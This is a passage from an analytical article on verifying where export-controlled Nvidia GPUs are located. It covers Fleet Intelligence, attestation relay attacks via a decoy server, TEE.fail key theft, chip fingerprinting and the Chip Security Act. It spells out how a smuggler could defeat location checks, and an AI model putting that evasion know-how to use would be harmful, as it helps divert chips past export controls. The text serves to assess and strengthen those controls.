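In the second design, the agent answers the timed message and the GPU signs an attestation report separately. The response time then sets an upper limit on how far away the agent can be, but the agent can run on any computer.

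An owner could leave an inexpensive server in Kuala Lumpur and ship the GPU to Shanghai. The server would answer the timed messages in a few milliseconds. When a daily attestation challenge arrived, the server would forward it to Shanghai and return the GPU's signature. The extra trip takes about 40 milliseconds over fibre, which would hardly matter for a check that runs once a day. The owner would not need to change any firmware or break any signature, and Nvidia's dashboard would show a genuine GPU with approved firmware and a reply time that fits Kuala Lumpur.

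Nvidia's published material fits this design better. The agent is the part that communicates with Nvidia's cloud, and the only signatures Nvidia describes are for firmware measurements. Fleet Intelligence has no attestation on Hopper, so if the service times the reply there at all, the reply must be unsigned. Nvidia may have added a signed, timed reply to the newer GPUs without announcing it.

An auditor could test whether the service locates the GPU or only the agent by carrying out the attack. The auditor would put the agent on a server in one city and a Blackwell GPU in another, and forward the GPU's requests between them. If the dashboard still showed the GPU in the agent's city, the service would be locating only the agent. Reading the agent's public source and recording its network traffic would also help.

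### Reports relayed from another machine

Researchers have shown how a report can pass from one machine to another. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the confidential computing features of recent Intel and AMD processors. Using equipment they built for less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between a processor and its DDR5 memory and recovered secret keys, including those that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports.

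With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary virtual machine look like a protected one, then present it together with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The GPU's report doesn't identify the computer the GPU is in, so a customer would think that the GPU and the supposedly protected virtual machine belonged to the same system.

The relay didn't require a key from an Nvidia GPU, and the researchers didn't extract one. A fresh challenge wouldn't have stopped the relay, because a distant GPU can sign a new number too. For a location check, the remedy is to time the GPU's signature, or to use distance bounding if signing is too slow.

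*TEE.fail* also supports Monfared and colleagues' doubts about relying on an approved virtual machine, because a provider with a stolen key could forge the main processor's signature.

### Extracted keys

Even a signed and timed reply doesn't prove where the GPU is if the owner extracts the GPU's private key and gives it to a decoy in Kuala Lumpur. The decoy could also sign false firmware measurements.

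The cost to a smuggler depends largely on whether the GPU survives the key extraction. Opening a chip with an ion beam may destroy it, and the key to a GPU that no longer works is useless to the smuggler. To hide 1,000 GPUs, a smuggler must extract the key from each one and leave it working.

A flaw in SEC2's firmware that let the host read the key would be more dangerous, because owners could share a program that extracted it. No such leak from an Nvidia data-centre GPU is publicly known.

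Nvidia could revoke a stolen key's certificate once it learned of the theft, but replies signed with the key would look normal. An inspector could find the decoy by asking to see the GPU.

### Recognizing a chip by its physical differences

Tee and Happel's 2026 fingerprinting proposal addresses the risk that someone could extract a GPU's stored key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between the circuits of any two GPUs of the same model. If a test could measure those differences reliably, a regulator could recognize a particular chip without relying only on the key. A smuggler who copied the key would also have to imitate the chip's physical behaviour.

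A fingerprint that works on a small sample of GPUs may not work in a large fleet. If a fingerprint correctly distinguishes all 30 GPUs in a laboratory, it has produced no false matches among 435 possible pairs, but its false-match rate could still plausibly be up to about 0.7%. At that rate, one chip in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs could resemble nearly 700 others. A smuggler with a large stock could look for a lookalike to leave behind, but would still have to give up one GPU for each one hidden. Testers would also have to show that the fingerprint stays stable as a chip warms up and ages.

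Fingerprinting is vulnerable to the same relay attack as attestation. If the measurement takes several seconds, an owner can forward the request to the real GPU in China and return the real fingerprint. If the owner's software reports the result, the owner may be able to save it and submit it again. A fingerprint would therefore be evidence of location only if the check used an unpredictable challenge and a short time limit.

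### What Congress may require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching House bill from Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others, according to Transformer. In early December 2026 the act was close to passing but was not yet law.

Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures to the annual US defence bill. Newsroom America names the Chip Security Act as one of three chip-security bills being considered for the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three such bills. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and congressional leaders could release the text within days. Congress would still have to pass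 the defence bill, and the president would have to sign it.

The Chip Security Act might not require a location check based on timing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic visits to the data centre would count. Rehman reads this as letting the department choose among the options, any one of which would be enough.

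Fleet Intelligence might therefore meet the requirement in its present form. But the text also calls, as far as practicable, for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The department could use that phrase to require a timed reply signed by the GPU.

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that periodic inspections give an owner time to move evidence, so inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. An owner may also be unwilling to let inspectors see every machine. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. He had the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang also said he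 believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection is separate from the argument that the bill would create backdoors. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia took a different view in private, and that when he discussed technical safeguards with its representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

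Foster's account is second-hand and he is a cosponsor of the bill, but Nvidia's actions since then support it. Nvidia will require location verification from its own customers, so it can hardly consider all such verification infeasible. The association's claim that the verification is "untested" is stronger. The software has run on 100,000 GPUs, which shows that it works for cooperative customers, but no public test has shown how it performs against an owner who relays the replies.

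According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the GPU could not connect without a verified licence.

### Who could forge each claim

| Claim | Who or what signs it | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine GPU with this identity exists (Blackwell, Vera Rubin) | The GPU | Someone who extracts its key |
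| A genuine GPU with this identity exists (Hopper, in Fleet Intelligence) | Nobody | The owner |
| The GPU is inside this particular server | Nobody | The owner, by relaying reports from another machine |
| The vBIOS matches Nvidia's reference values | The GPU, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Someone who extracts the key or defeats the measurement |
| The GSP firmware is an approved version | The GPU in confidential computing mode; not public outside it | Someone with the key, or the owner if the report doesn't measure this firmware |
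| The report is new | The GPU, by signing the challenge | The owner, if host software chooses the challenge |
| The server belongs to this compute zone | Nobody | The customer, if it assigns the zone |
| The GPU is within a given distance, based on a timed GPU signature | The GPU | Someone with the key, or an owner who can sign faster than the server allows for |
| The GPU is within a given distance, based on a timed agent reply | Nobody inside the GPU | The owner, with any computer near the landmark server |
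| Utilization, power and temperature | Nobody inside the GPU | The owner |
| An inspector saw the GPU at the site | The inspector | A dishonest inspector, or an owner who shows a substitute GPU |
| A permitted customer is using the GPU | Nobody | The provider or its tenant |
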